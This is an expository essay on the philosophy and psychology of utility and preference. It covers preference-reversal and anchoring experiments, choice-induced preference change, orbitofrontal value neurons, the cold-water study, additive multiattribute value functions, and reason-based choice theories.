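Noise can explain only a limited gap between choices and prices. Suppose noise is equally likely to push an answer in either direction. Anyone who prefers the safe bet will then choose it at least half the time and price it higher at least half the time, and anyone who prefers the long shot will do each at most half the time. So the proportion choosing the safe bet can exceed the proportion pricing it higher by at most 50 percentage points.

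Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, found a larger gap between choices and valuations. They offered 184 people an 80 per cent chance of £12 or a 25 per cent chance of £50. People chose the first, safer bet 80 per cent of the time. But when they used a slider to show how much each bet was worth to them, only 25 of the 184, or 14 per cent, typically valued the safer bet more. This gap of 66 percentage points is too large for stable preferences with this sort of noise to explain.

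The experiment also had a better way to measure what the bets were worth to people. Each person chose repeatedly between each bet and sums of money from £4 to £11. If she usually took the bet over £6 but usually took £7 over the bet, the bet was worth about £6.50 to her. By this measure, only 12 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite, compared with 117 and one when people valued the bets with the slider. Of those 117 people, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

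These results matter to anyone who defines utility by preference. Suppose Bob sets the slider at £18 for the long shot and £9 for the safe bet. He seems to prefer the long shot to £12, and £12 to the safe bet. If he also chooses the safe bet over the long shot, his preferences form a cycle and no utility function can represent them. But most people's choices contained no such cycle, so a constructivist can define preference by choice alone and keep the utility function. The constructivist then has to treat Bob's slider settings as something other than expressions of preference, even though Bob was trying to say what the bets were worth to him.

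The data give little support to the realist's hope that one set of desires lies behind both kinds of answer and the slider just distorts it. People who set the slider much higher for the long shot than for the safe bet did the same with a second pair of bets, and the rank correlation was 0.889 (1 would mean people came in exactly the same order both times). But the difference between a person's two slider values was almost uncorrelated (0.005) with the difference between the values inferred from their choices. The slider seems to measure something fairly stable, but it isn't what people's choices between bets and money reveal. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either one the true preference.

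Other evidence supports the realist more. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people take longer over choices that conflict with the prices they gave the bets. This makes sense if people evaluate both bets before choosing and reversals tend to happen when the evaluations are close. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that people who value a lottery highly tend to favour it when they choose, with a typical correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4.

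### Prices from arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to influence what people would pay by showing them an irrelevant number. In one of their six experiments, they showed 55 business students goods including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

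The students' prices were still consistent in other ways. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this combination of arbitrary price levels and consistent rankings *coherent arbitrariness*. An economist who saw only how each student's prices varied with quality could easily conclude that the student had stable preferences, even though a random number had helped set the general level of those prices.

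Later studies found smaller effects. *Replicating anchoring effects* (Collins) reports that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods, and none on the prices of lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early reports. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. Arbitrary numbers can influence prices, but we shouldn't expect effects as large as the tripling of the keyboard's price.

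If a social security number raises the price Nora will pay for the keyboard, then how much she already wanted it can't be the only cause of that price. But she may well have preferred the keyboard to the trackball before the experiment. The results are therefore a bigger problem for the view that Nora has a precise money value for everything than for the view that she only ranks things.

A realist can reply that Nora may want the keyboard exactly as much as before but not know how to turn that desire into a price, which leaves her open to suggestion. Similarly, hearing an irrelevant number changes people's guesses about a suitcase's weight without changing the weight itself. The reply is reasonable, but we can check the suitcase's weight on a scale. The realist needs a way to measure Nora's desire, other than the price she names, before he can say that it stayed the same.

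### Does choosing change what people like?

A choice, like a stated price, may shape a preference that was vague before. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp. He then let students choose one of two items as a gift, and asked them to rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's to fall, especially when the student had first rated the two about equally. This didn't happen with students who received an item without choosing it. Psychologists explained that people are uncomfortable about rejecting something good, and feel better if they come to like it less.

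More than fifty years later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this method can produce the same result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose Nora's ratings vary a little from day today, and average 6 for the toaster and 4 for the lamp. On the first day she happens to rate both at 5, so the experimenter asks her to choose between them. She chooses the toaster because she likes it better. When she rates the items again, her ratings are likely to be closer to 6 and 4. She preferred the toaster all along, and her choice was only evidence of that, but the new gap in her ratings makes it look as if choosing changed her preferences.

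Chen and Risen confirmed this by asking some people to rate items twice before choosing. The items that people later chose had already risen in the ratings compared with the items they later rejected. Choosing could not have caused this change because it came after both ratings.

One way to test whether choosing changes preferences is to have people rate the options twice. If it does, ratings of the chosen and rejected options should move further apart when people choose before the second rating than when they choose after it. Another way is to make sure the choice can't reflect any preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash by too fast to read consciously, but the screen actually showed nonsense symbols. People picked one side and then learned which destination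 they had supposedly chosen. They later rated that destination higher than before, but their ratings didn't rise this way when a computer made the choice.

In their 2021 meta-analysis, *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Hadar Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing seems to change what people like, though Brehm's method exaggerated the effect.

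The change may come before the choice. In 2020 Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau suggested that people rethink how much they like two similar options while deciding between them. If so, thinking harder about toast while deciding leads Nora both to rate the toaster higher and to choose it, and the choice itself doesn't change her rating. However, Sharot's participants had nothing to think about when they chose, so rethinking probably doesn't fully explain the change.

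In these experiments, the choice or the act of deciding partly causes the later preference. This is a problem for anyone who says that preferring the toaster is the same as choosing it on that occasion, because the choice could not then change the preference. A constructivist can give Nora a new utility function after she chooses. A realist can say that her desire for the toaster grew, which assumes that she already had some desire for it. The effect is small and is clearest for options that people initially liked about equally. It gives us no reason to think Nora prefers tea to water only because she once chose tea.

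### Value signals in the brain

If utility is a real quantity that produces choices, we might be able to find it in the brain. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded 931 neurons in two monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two drinks by looking towards the one they wanted.

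If a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of grape juice as three drops of water, we can say that a drop of juice is worth three drops of water to it. When experimenters offered a monkey choices like this, some neurons fired faster when there was more of one particular drink on offer. Others followed the value of whichever drink the monkey chose, so they fired about as fast for one drop of juice as for three drops of water. A third group signalled only which drink it had chosen. The firing did not depend on which side the drink was on or which way the monkey looked, and some of it occurred before the monkey was allowed to respond.

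The researchers inferred the three-to-one exchange rate from the monkey's choices, so preferences still came first as evidence. But the method didn't guarantee that any neuron would follow that rate. A realist can fairly say that he expected this sort of result and that a constructivist had no reason to predict it.

Neurons might track value without affecting choice, as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving it. Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices* (2020) by passing an electric current through that region while monkeys considered their options. A weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in the direction the researchers had predicted it would if it raised the value of the offers. A strong current made their choices more erratic. This is much better evidence that the signals help to cause choices,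 although a current affects many neurons at once, including some with other functions.

In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain may not normally use economic value to choose. By economic value they mean a single scale on which the brain can compare any two goods and measure how much better one is than the other. A neuron whose activity tracks value in one task might be responding to something else that rises with value, such as how much attention an offer attracts.

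They also describe how an animal could learn to choose without such a scale. A monkey might learn directly what to do in each situation, such as looking left when it sees one yellow square on the left and two blue ones on the right. Each reward would strengthen the action that led to it. After enough practice, the monkey would choose consistently and a utility function could describe its choices, even though it had never given either drink a value. People may also use rules of thumb, like the priority heuristic, that compare options one feature at a time.

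The electric current doesn't completely rule this out, since changing a learned tendency to act might also change choices in a predictable way. A better test would use pairs of drinks that the monkey hasn't seen together. If the monkey has only learned what to do in familiar situations, it should struggle with a new pair. If it has a value for each drink, it can compare them.

If the realists are right, the brain's value signals would cause choices, but we still couldn't read utilities directly off them. Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. When a session includes larger amounts of juice, each extra drop increases the firing rate by less. The rate therefore has no fixed unit, and a difference of ten spikes a second may represent one drop in one session and three in another. We also can't tell from the recordings whether Nora averages her utilities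 u or multiplies the values v = eᵘ, unless we know how later stages of the brain combine the signals.

A constructivist about definition can accept all of this if he has another word for what the neurons signal, but he can't deny that something in the monkey corresponds to the numbers. The implications are less clear for people choosing between a job in Leeds and one in Lisbon, because they haven't made the same choice hundreds of times, as the monkey did for drops of juice.

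### A longer time in cold water

Daniel Kahneman revived Jevons's idea of utility as an amount of feeling, added up over time. He called this *experienced utility*, and called the utility we infer from choices *decision utility*. If experienced utility explains preferences, people who have had two painful experiences should prefer to repeat the one with less total pain.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and three colleagues asked 32 men to hold one hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, but the men then kept their hand in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The men used their other hand to report their discomfort from moment to moment. The experimenters then told them they had to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

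The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain, yet 22 of the 32 men chose to repeat the long one. Kahneman and colleagues explained that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The two trials were about equally painful at their worst, but the long one ended less painfully.

Most of the men also said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was a mistake on Kahneman's measure, so they probably weren't knowingly choosing more pain because they like things to improve. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) found something similar in a larger study of 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly selected half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These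 patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

This counts against Jevons on two kinds of priority. The men preferred the trial with more total discomfort, so total discomfort didn't cause their preference in the way he supposed. We also can't treat their choice as proof of which trial felt worse. But their memories of discomfort may still have caused the preference, so the result doesn't count against a realist who takes utility to be strength of desire. Such a realist can say that the men had a stronger desire to avoid the short trial because they remembered it as worse.

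Whether the men's choices were justified is a separate question. Someone who thinks the amount of pain is what counts can tell the 22 men that they chose badly, and many of them would probably agree if they saw their own reports from the two trials. A utility function that represents their choices can't support this criticism, because it gives the longer trial the higher number.

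## What are "values" when the word names parts of a utility function?

People who criticise a choice often say that it doesn't fit the chooser's values. They seem to mean something that underlies her utility function. But decision theorists also use "values" for several parts of the function itself, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

Suppose Nora has two new job offers. A city bank would pay her £80,000 but is 60 minutes from home. A local firm would pay £60,000 and is 10 minutes away. We score both jobs on the two attributes she cares about. The salary score runs from 0 for £40,000 to 1 for £80,000, and the commute score from 0 for 60 minutes to 1 for 10 minutes, with equal steps in between. We then multiply the salary score by 0.6 and the commute score by 0.4, and add the results.

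| | Bank | Local firm |
|---|---|---|
| Salary score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Commute score | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 |

Nora prefers the local firm. Somebody who talks about her "values" might mean any of these:

- the attributes she cares about, which are salary and commute
- the score on each attribute, such as 0.5 for £60,000
- the weights, 0.6 and 0.4
- the total for each job, 0.6 or 0.7
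- the ends or moral convictions that give her reasons to care about salary and commuting

The table shows everything on this list except the ends and convictions. Nora may want a short commute because she thinks she ought to be home to cook for her elderly father. Somebody else might have the same numbers because he wants more time for tennis.

### What a weight measures

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) sets out the standard form of these functions, in which the worst level of each attribute scores 0, the best scores 1, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight therefore depends on which levels we count as worst and best, so a larger weight on salary than on commuting doesn't by itself show that Nora cares more about salary.

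Suppose we extend the salary scale to £120,000 because a third employer pays that much. The scale now covers £80,000 rather than £40,000, so going from bottom to top matters twice as much to Nora. Her weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 1.2 and 0.4. We divide both by 1.6 so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The bank now gets 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the local firm gets 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.4375. These are the old totals divided by 1.6, so her preferences are the same.

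She also still trades money for time at the same rate. On both scales, cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10 is worth about £26,700 a year to her, or £533 a minute. We learn much more about her from this figure than from the weight of 0.6.

If we extended the scale but kept the old weights, we would double the price she puts on her time and get some of her preferences wrong. She prefers the bank to a job that pays £50,000 and is 10 minutes away, and on the original scale the bank scores 0.6 and that job scores 0.55. With the longer scale and the old weights, the bank would score 0.3 and the other job 0.475.

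In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) describes differing values as different weights on particular goods. He values opportunities to add to knowledge, while a financial adviser may value an opulent lifestyle. This is a natural way to talk, but we can't compare two people's weights unless they use the same scales. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the longer salary scale has exactly the same preferences as Nora, so he doesn't value money more than she does.

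### When we can add up the scores

In general, an additive value function has the form

V(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where x₁ is the option's level on the first attribute, and v₁ is what that level contributes to the total. For Nora, each contribution is a weight multiplied by a score.

Not all preferences fit this form. Suppose someone prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. If we added a number for the food to a number for the wine, his preference with meat would require red to have the higher number, and his preference with fish would require white to have it. We could replace the colour of the wine with a new attribute, how well it goes with the food. But then we can't score the wine until we know what he is eating, so we haven't valued the two parts separately.

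With three or more attributes, the main condition is *mutual preferential independence*. It requires that a person's preferences about any group of attributes don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Suppose Nora also cares about how many days a week she can work from home. She always prefers more pay, a shorter commute and more days at home. But she may give up £20,000 for a shorter commute if she has to travel five days a week, and only £4,000 if she travels once. The condition fails because her trade-off between pay and commuting depends on how many days she works from home.

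With only two attributes, independence is much weaker. It requires that Nora prefer higher pay whatever the commute, and a shorter commute whatever the pay, but there is no third attribute that her trade-offs could depend on. We therefore need an extra cancellation condition, called the Thomsen condition. Suppose Nora is indifferent between the jobs in each of these pairs:

- £40,000 with 30 minutes, and £50,000 with 45 minutes
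- £50,000 with 15 minutes, and £60,000 with 30 minutes

Let f be the contribution of salary in thousands of pounds and g the contribution of commuting. If the total is additive, then

f(40) + g(30) = f(50) + g(45)

f(50) + g(15) = f(60) + g(30)

Adding these equations and cancelling f(50) and g(30) from both sides gives f(40) + g(15) = f(60) + g(45). So Nora must also be indifferent between £40,000 with 15 minutes and £60,000 with 45 minutes. If she strictly prefers one of them, no additive function represents her preferences, even though she always wants more money and less travel.

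We sometimes need the Thomsen condition even when there are three attributes. Existence theorems also assume that some attributes are *solvable*, which roughly means that we can adjust them finely enough to offset changes in the others. We can adjust a salary by a pound, but an employer may offer only whole days at home. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, independence alone is enough only if at least three attributes are solvable. If only two are, we also need the Thomsen condition.

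An additive function doesn't require each further unit of an attribute to add the same amount. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the example of somebody who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If value rose in proportion to the number of each garment, her first preference would imply that the six pairs were better. But her value function can still be additive if, for example, three pairs of trousers contribute 5, six pairs 6, and three jackets 4. Three pairs are then worth more than three jackets (5 against 4), and three of each are worth more than six pairs (9 against 6).

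### Where the scores come from

We gave £60,000 a salary score of 0.5 because it is halfway between £40,000 and £80,000. But Nora might care more about the first £20,000 of that range than about the second, so we need a way to measure her scores.

Bouyssou and Pirlot compare this problem with measuring length. To measure a plank, we can lay identical short rods end to end and count how many match its length. We can't lay Nora's satisfactions with her salary end to end, but we can use another attribute as the rod by asking how much extra commuting she would accept for a pay rise.

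Suppose she has a 10-minute commute and would accept up to 37.5 more minutes for a rise from £40,000 to £60,000. Starting from the same 10 minutes, she would also accept up to 37.5 more for a rise from £60,000 to £80,000. Both rises are worth the same amount of commuting, so £60,000 scores halfway between £40,000 and £80,000. Repeating the question for smaller rises gives the rest of the scores. If the independence conditions hold, her preferences fix the additive function up to positive affine transformation. This gives us more than an ordinal scale without asking her about any gambles.

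A quicker method is to ask her directly which rise would be the bigger improvement. Smith and Dyer give the example of a new doctor who rates five cities where she might work. San Francisco gets 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The numbers represent both her ranking and her strength of preference, so she thinks moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Decision analysts call a function with both features a *measurable* value function.

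A constructivist will be suspicious of these numbers, because no choice the doctor makes between cities can show that one improvement is bigger than another. The economist Mark Machina said that if asked to compare two improvements this way, he would ask what the question meant. A realist will think the doctor has told us something about her desires, and most people would understand her well enough. But even if strengths of preference are real, they needn't match the scores we get from trade-offs.

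In Smith and Dyer's main example, a person's strengths of preference among lives are proportional to the quality of the life multiplied by the square root of its length, if her consumption is fixed. Quality ranges from 0.2 to 1. If we ask her for the quality that is halfway between these in value, she will say 0.6. But she also has these preferences:

- 50 years at quality 0.2 is as good as 10 years at quality 0.447.
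- 50 years at quality 0.447 is as good as 10 years at quality 1.

She would give up 40 years for either improvement, so 0.447 is the halfway point on the additive scale. An analyst who used 0.6 and then added up the scores would predict that she'd give up as many years to go from 0.2 to 0.6 as from 0.6 to 1. But starting from 50 years, she would give up about 44 for the first improvement and 32 for the second.

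This mistake is easy to make in practice. Smith and Dyer wrote their paper after disagreeing about a 1998 study for the US Air Force, which used 134 attributes to evaluate 43 proposed systems. The analysts had the project teams agree on the shape of the scale for each attribute, then weighted the scores and added them up. Dyer pointed out that setting each scale separately, without trade-offs, assumes that the scores measure strength of preference. Setting scales this way also requires more than mutual preferential independence. For example, the length of Nora's commute must not affect how much of an improvement a rise in salary seems to her.

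### Value functions and utility functions

Even when we measure an additive function correctly, Nora's preferences don't show that she adds anything up. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of the sum turns it into a product. The bank's total of 0.6 becomes e⁰·⁶ = 1.82, and the local firm's 0.7 becomes e⁰·⁷ = 2.01, which is the product of a salary factor of e⁰·³ = 1.35 and a commute factor of e⁰·⁴ = 1.49. As with Nora's utilities for drinks, both methods rank the options in the same way.

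If a function only has to represent Nora's preferences among jobs, we have no reason to think the sum describes her mind better than the product does. The two are no longer interchangeable if the differences between totals must also match how strongly she prefers one job to another, or if we use the totals to calculate expected utilities.

Decision analysts often distinguish a *value function* from a *utility function*. A value function represents preferences among certain outcomes, such as jobs whose pay and location Nora knows. A utility function also represents preferences among gambles, which are ranked by its expected value. Both rank the certain outcomes in the same order, so each is a strictly increasing function of the other, but they can have different shapes.

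Suppose the additive function V represents Nora's preferences among jobs, and we offer her two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss A | £80,000 and 10 minutes (V = 1) | £40,000 and 60 minutes (V = 0) |
| Toss B | £80,000 and 60 minutes (V = 0.6) | £40,000 and 10 minutes (V = 0.4) |

Nora is cautious and is indifferent between toss A and the job with £40,000 and 10 minutes. If we set the utilities of the best and worst jobs at 1 and 0, that job has a value of 0.4 but a utility of 0.5. Toss B gives her either that job or a better one, so she should prefer toss B to toss A.

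But both tosses give her an even chance of each salary and an even chance of each commute. If her utility were the sum of a number for salary and a number for commute, the tosses would have the same expected utility. So her utility function isn't additive, although her value function is. We could add utilities for separate attributes only if her preferences among gambles depended on the chances for each attribute by itself, and not on which salary comes with which commute.

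If V measures the strength of Nora's preferences, it shows how much she wants each job, and the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 shows her attitude to risk. But if V only represents her ranking of the jobs, we could have used the exponential of V instead, and the difference between value and utility would be quite different. The same difficulty arose with Bob, whose choices among lotteries couldn't show whether he was bored with money or afraid of losing.

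### Do reasons explain preferences?

We worked out Nora's scores, weights and totals from her preferences, so a constructivist can accept them all as descriptions of those preferences. But her wish to look after her father seems to be *why* she prefers the local firm.

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) develops a formal theory of such explanations. In this theory, a motivating reason is a proposition that may affect a person's preferences about the options it is true of. If somebody goes to a café because she craves coffee, one of her motivating reasons is that the café has coffee. A person's preferences depend on which reasons currently motivate her and on her *weighing relation*, which is Dietrich and List's term for how she ranks combinations of reasons.

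They give the example of a voter who considers two facts about a health policy, whether it covers everyone and whether it is cheap for him. In the simplest case, he gives universal cover a weight of 2 and low cost a weight of 1.

| Policy | Both reasons motivate him | Only cheapness motivates him |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and cheap | 3 | 1 |
| Universal, not cheap | 2 | 0 |
| Cheap, not universal | 1 | 1 |
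| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When both reasons motivate him, he prefers a universal policy that is expensive for him over a cheap one that leaves people out. If he stops thinking about other people, he prefers the cheap one. His preferences have changed, although his weights and his beliefs about the policies haven't.

The theory doesn't generally require weights. Dietrich and List prove that a weighing relation exists if and only if the person's preferences satisfy two conditions:

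- She is indifferent between options if the same motivating reasons are true of both.
- If new reasons start to motivate her, but none of them is true of either of two options, her preference between those options stays the same.

The second condition may seem to have counterexamples. Suppose a man who prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant starts caring whether his dinner comes with Bordeaux. Neither place serves wine, but he now prefers the vegan one. Dietrich and List reply that another reason must have started to motivate him too, the sophistication of the food, which applies to the vegan restaurant. That is plausible, but if we can always add another reason when a prediction fails, no preference could ever show the theory to be wrong.

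The weighing relation also needn't be transitive. Suppose every car on the market has exactly two of three features: the Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer might rank speed above size when only those two features motivate her, size above environmental friendliness when only those two do, and environmental friendliness above speed when only those two do. Her preferences among the three cars can still be transitive in each state of mind. This couldn't happen if the market also had cars with one feature or none, because she would then have to rank the single features against one another when all three motivated her.

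Dietrich and List's theorem, like the theorems about utility, starts with preferences. It takes one preference ordering for each set of motivating reasons and proves that a weighing relation exists that represents them all, so it doesn't show that reasons come before preferences. Dietrich and List leave open what the weighing relation is. It might consist of judgements about which combinations of reasons are better. Or it might be a disposition to prefer some combinations to others, in which case we would be explaining particular preferences by more general ones.

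But the theory can explain something if we have independent evidence of a person's reasons. Dietrich and List suggest that a reason may start to motivate someone when she pays attention to it, or when she vividly understands what it involves. A policy maker who has only an abstract idea of war may favour invading a country to get cheap oil, and change his mind after hearing from people who have lived through a war. If we know what he heard and what he thought about, we can predict the change before he makes another choice. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) extends the approach to reasons that depend on the menu, such as whether an option conforms to a social norm. This would cover the polite guest who leaves the largest apple.

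Such explanations don't support realism about utility, because the reasons needn't have numerical strengths. Nora can decide that looking after her father matters more than an extra £20,000 without assigning a number to how much either matters.

They also don't show that the preferences are justified. The prospect of cheap oil may explain why the policy maker wants a war, but it is hardly a good reason for one. In Dietrich and List's theory, someone can go wrong by being motivated by the wrong reasons or by weighing the right ones badly.

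Research on AI can also confuse totals with reasons. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted utility functions to their answers, and called the results the models' values. These are values in the sense of totals, and a good fit doesn't show what ends, if any, lay behind the answers.

### Causes and objects of preference

Even if Nora's convictions cause her preferences, we have to be careful about where we put them in a utility function. Suppose she becomes more convinced that she should look after her father, and her weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each. The local firm's total rises from 0.7 to 0.75. The higher total doesn't mean she prefers having the stronger conviction, or that it has made her better off.

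Broome gives a more general version of this point. Suppose your preferences between comfort and excitement depend on your age t, and this function represents them, where c is your comfort and e your excitement:

U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

As you get older, comfort counts for more and excitement for less. We can also multiply U by 100/t to get another function, V. At any given age, U and V rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way. But here is what happens to somebody with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, using natural logarithms:

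| Age | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.85 | 9.63 |
| 60 | 3.93 | 6.55 |

U rises with age and V falls, but they represent the same preferences, so neither change can mean that you like or dislike getting older. In both functions, age is a cause of your preferences, which are about comfort and excitement.

The same thing can be both a cause and an object of someone's preferences. You might have preferences about your own age, and Nora might wish she cared less about money. But we would need to find out about those preferences separately.

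Some economists overlooked this when they tried to compare different people's wellbeing. They argued that if we include everything that causes people's preferences among the things they have preferences about, then everyone must have the same preferences. Broome replies that he prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's, even though he knows he would value knowledge differently if he were an adviser. He judges both lives by the values he has now, and an adviser, whose values are different, may have the opposite preference.

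### Can we value an outcome piece by piece?

The philosopher Paul Weirich builds the utility of an outcome from a person's desires. We want some things, such as money, mainly for what they bring, and other things for their own sake. *Intrinsic utility* measures how much somebody wants a state of affairs for what it logically involves, ignoring anything else it might cause. Some intrinsic desires rest on others. Nora's desire for both health and wisdom, for example, rests on her desire for each. Weirich calls an intrinsic desire basic if it doesn't rest on any other intrinsic desire. The utility of a complete possible world for Nora is then the sum of the intrinsic utilities of everything in it for which she has a basic intrinsic desire or aversion.

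This is a realist theory, because the strengths of Nora's desires explain the utility of each world and therefore her preferences. It can also account for the red and white wine, since the diner may have a basic desire for a pleasant meal and want a certain colour of wine only because of its effect on the meal. But we have to know which of his desires are basic and how strong they are. If we work this out only by finding numbers whose sums fit his preferences, we have another representation of them rather than an explanation.

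Another question is which features of an outcome we may count. In *Localism in decision theory* (2017), Schwarz uses "localism" for the view that we should count only a restricted list of features, such as how much money a person ends up with. He thinks this leaves out things people reasonably care about. For example, someone may refuse to sell a concert ticket for $50 even though he wouldn't have paid $50 for it, because he dislikes giving up what he has. People also care about fairness, integrity, and the risks they take.

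Buchak defends localism by arguing that if we can put anything into the outcomes, we can make any choices fit expected utility theory. Schwarz accepts that the theory then puts no limits on choices by themselves, but it still determines what a person should choose given her beliefs and desires. He thinks we could also rule out bizarre desires directly, such as a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217. Localism allows this desire even though it excludes a desire for fairness.

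Schwarz's reply works well if we can find out what somebody desires without relying on her choices, which a realist needs to do anyway. It is less useful to a constructivist who has only choices to go on. She needs some limit on how outcomes are described, because without one those choices can't conflict with anything.

We can reject localism and still divide an outcome's value into parts. Nora could have a basic desire to treat her father fairly and another to avoid risk, and Weirich's sum could include both. Weirich argued that Allais's choices are a problem only for localist versions of decision theory. Whether we can add the values depends on whether each desire counts for the same amount whatever else is true, not on how many features we include.

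### Utility without complete worlds

Weirich's sum gives the utility of a complete world, but Nora has never thought about a complete world. The researcher Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that she doesn't need to. His target is a view he calls *reductive utility*, which makes three claims:

- A possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
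- A rational agent has a utility function that gives each world a number.
- This function is computable, meaning that a program could work out the number to any accuracy we want.

On this view, if Nora cares about beauty, her utility function must be able to work out which things are beautiful from a description of every particle in the universe. The view also excludes some preferences that seem easy to understand. Suppose Nora can live forever, and she gets a utility of 10 if she ever presses a certain button and −10 if she never does. A program could search her history day by day and stop when it found a press. But if she never pressed the button, the search would never end, because no finite number of days would show that the answer was −10.

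Demski uses the Bolker–Jeffrey theory to show that we don't have to start with the utilities of complete worlds and calculate all other utilities from them. The theory assigns utilities directly to propositions, such as "I take the job in Leeds". There needn't even be complete worlds, since it may always be possible to add more detail to a description.

Nora can then use her credences to evaluate her situation with the button. Suppose she initially thinks there is a one-half chance that she will never press it, a quarter chance that she will press it on the first day, an eighth on the second, and so on. The expected utility is 0. If a day passes and she hasn't pressed it, her credence that she ever will falls to 1/3, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After three days it is about −7.8. She can update these numbers without inspecting an infinite history, and she can get the 10 by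 pressing the button.

Demski's own position is based more on *logical induction* than on the Bolker–Jeffrey theory. Logical induction lets an agent revise her expectations in any way that doesn't make her too easy to exploit through bets. On this approach, she doesn't need a utility function.

A reviewer of the essay doubted that either approach solves the problem in general. Suppose somebody picks a program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can simulate this process for as many days as we like, but no program can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down to any accuracy we want. So the expected utility isn't computable either. The reviewer also asked whether we need utility functions that no program can compute, and complained that Demski hadn't shown in detail how an agent should form its propositions or revise their utilities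 as it learns.

Demski later agreed that he had set up a false dichotomy, since one can, for example, give utilities to complete worlds without requiring a program to compute them. But his basic point doesn't depend on the button. Nora can want a quiet evening with her father without having ranked every possible universe that contains one. That account fits how people think much better than a function of complete worlds does.

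Demski's point is a problem for realists who think that the utilities of complete worlds come first and produce all our other evaluations, but not for realists who start with desires for ordinary things. Constructivists can accept it too, because preferences in the Bolker–Jeffrey theory are also about propositions, and Nora's utility for the quiet evening could just represent its place in her ranking.

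## Why maximise utility if utility only represents preferences?

Decision theorists also give advice, and their best-known rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The two sides disagree about what following this rule requires.

For a constructivist, Nora's utility function is whatever function represents her preferences. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, she already ranks her options by expected utility and cannot break the rule to maximise it. If they violate the axioms, she has no utility function to maximise. So the rule amounts to advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that on this view the link between preference and expected utility is a conceptual necessity and not a norm. If a calculation doesn't match Nora's preferences, the numbers in it were not her utilities.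 She can't use the rule to decide between Leeds and Lisbon, because she has no utilities to compare until she has a preference.

For a realist, the rule has more content. If utilities are strengths of desire, Nora can prefer an option with a lower expected utility, and the rule implies that she shouldn't. But a realist has to explain why she should average her strengths of desire rather than combine them in some other way. On one account of Bob's choices, he desires every pound equally but is cautious. A half chance of £100 then has the same average strength of desire for him as £50, yet he would rather have £21 than take the gamble. His preferences still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so he maximises the average of *some* function, but that function doesn't measure the strength of his desires.

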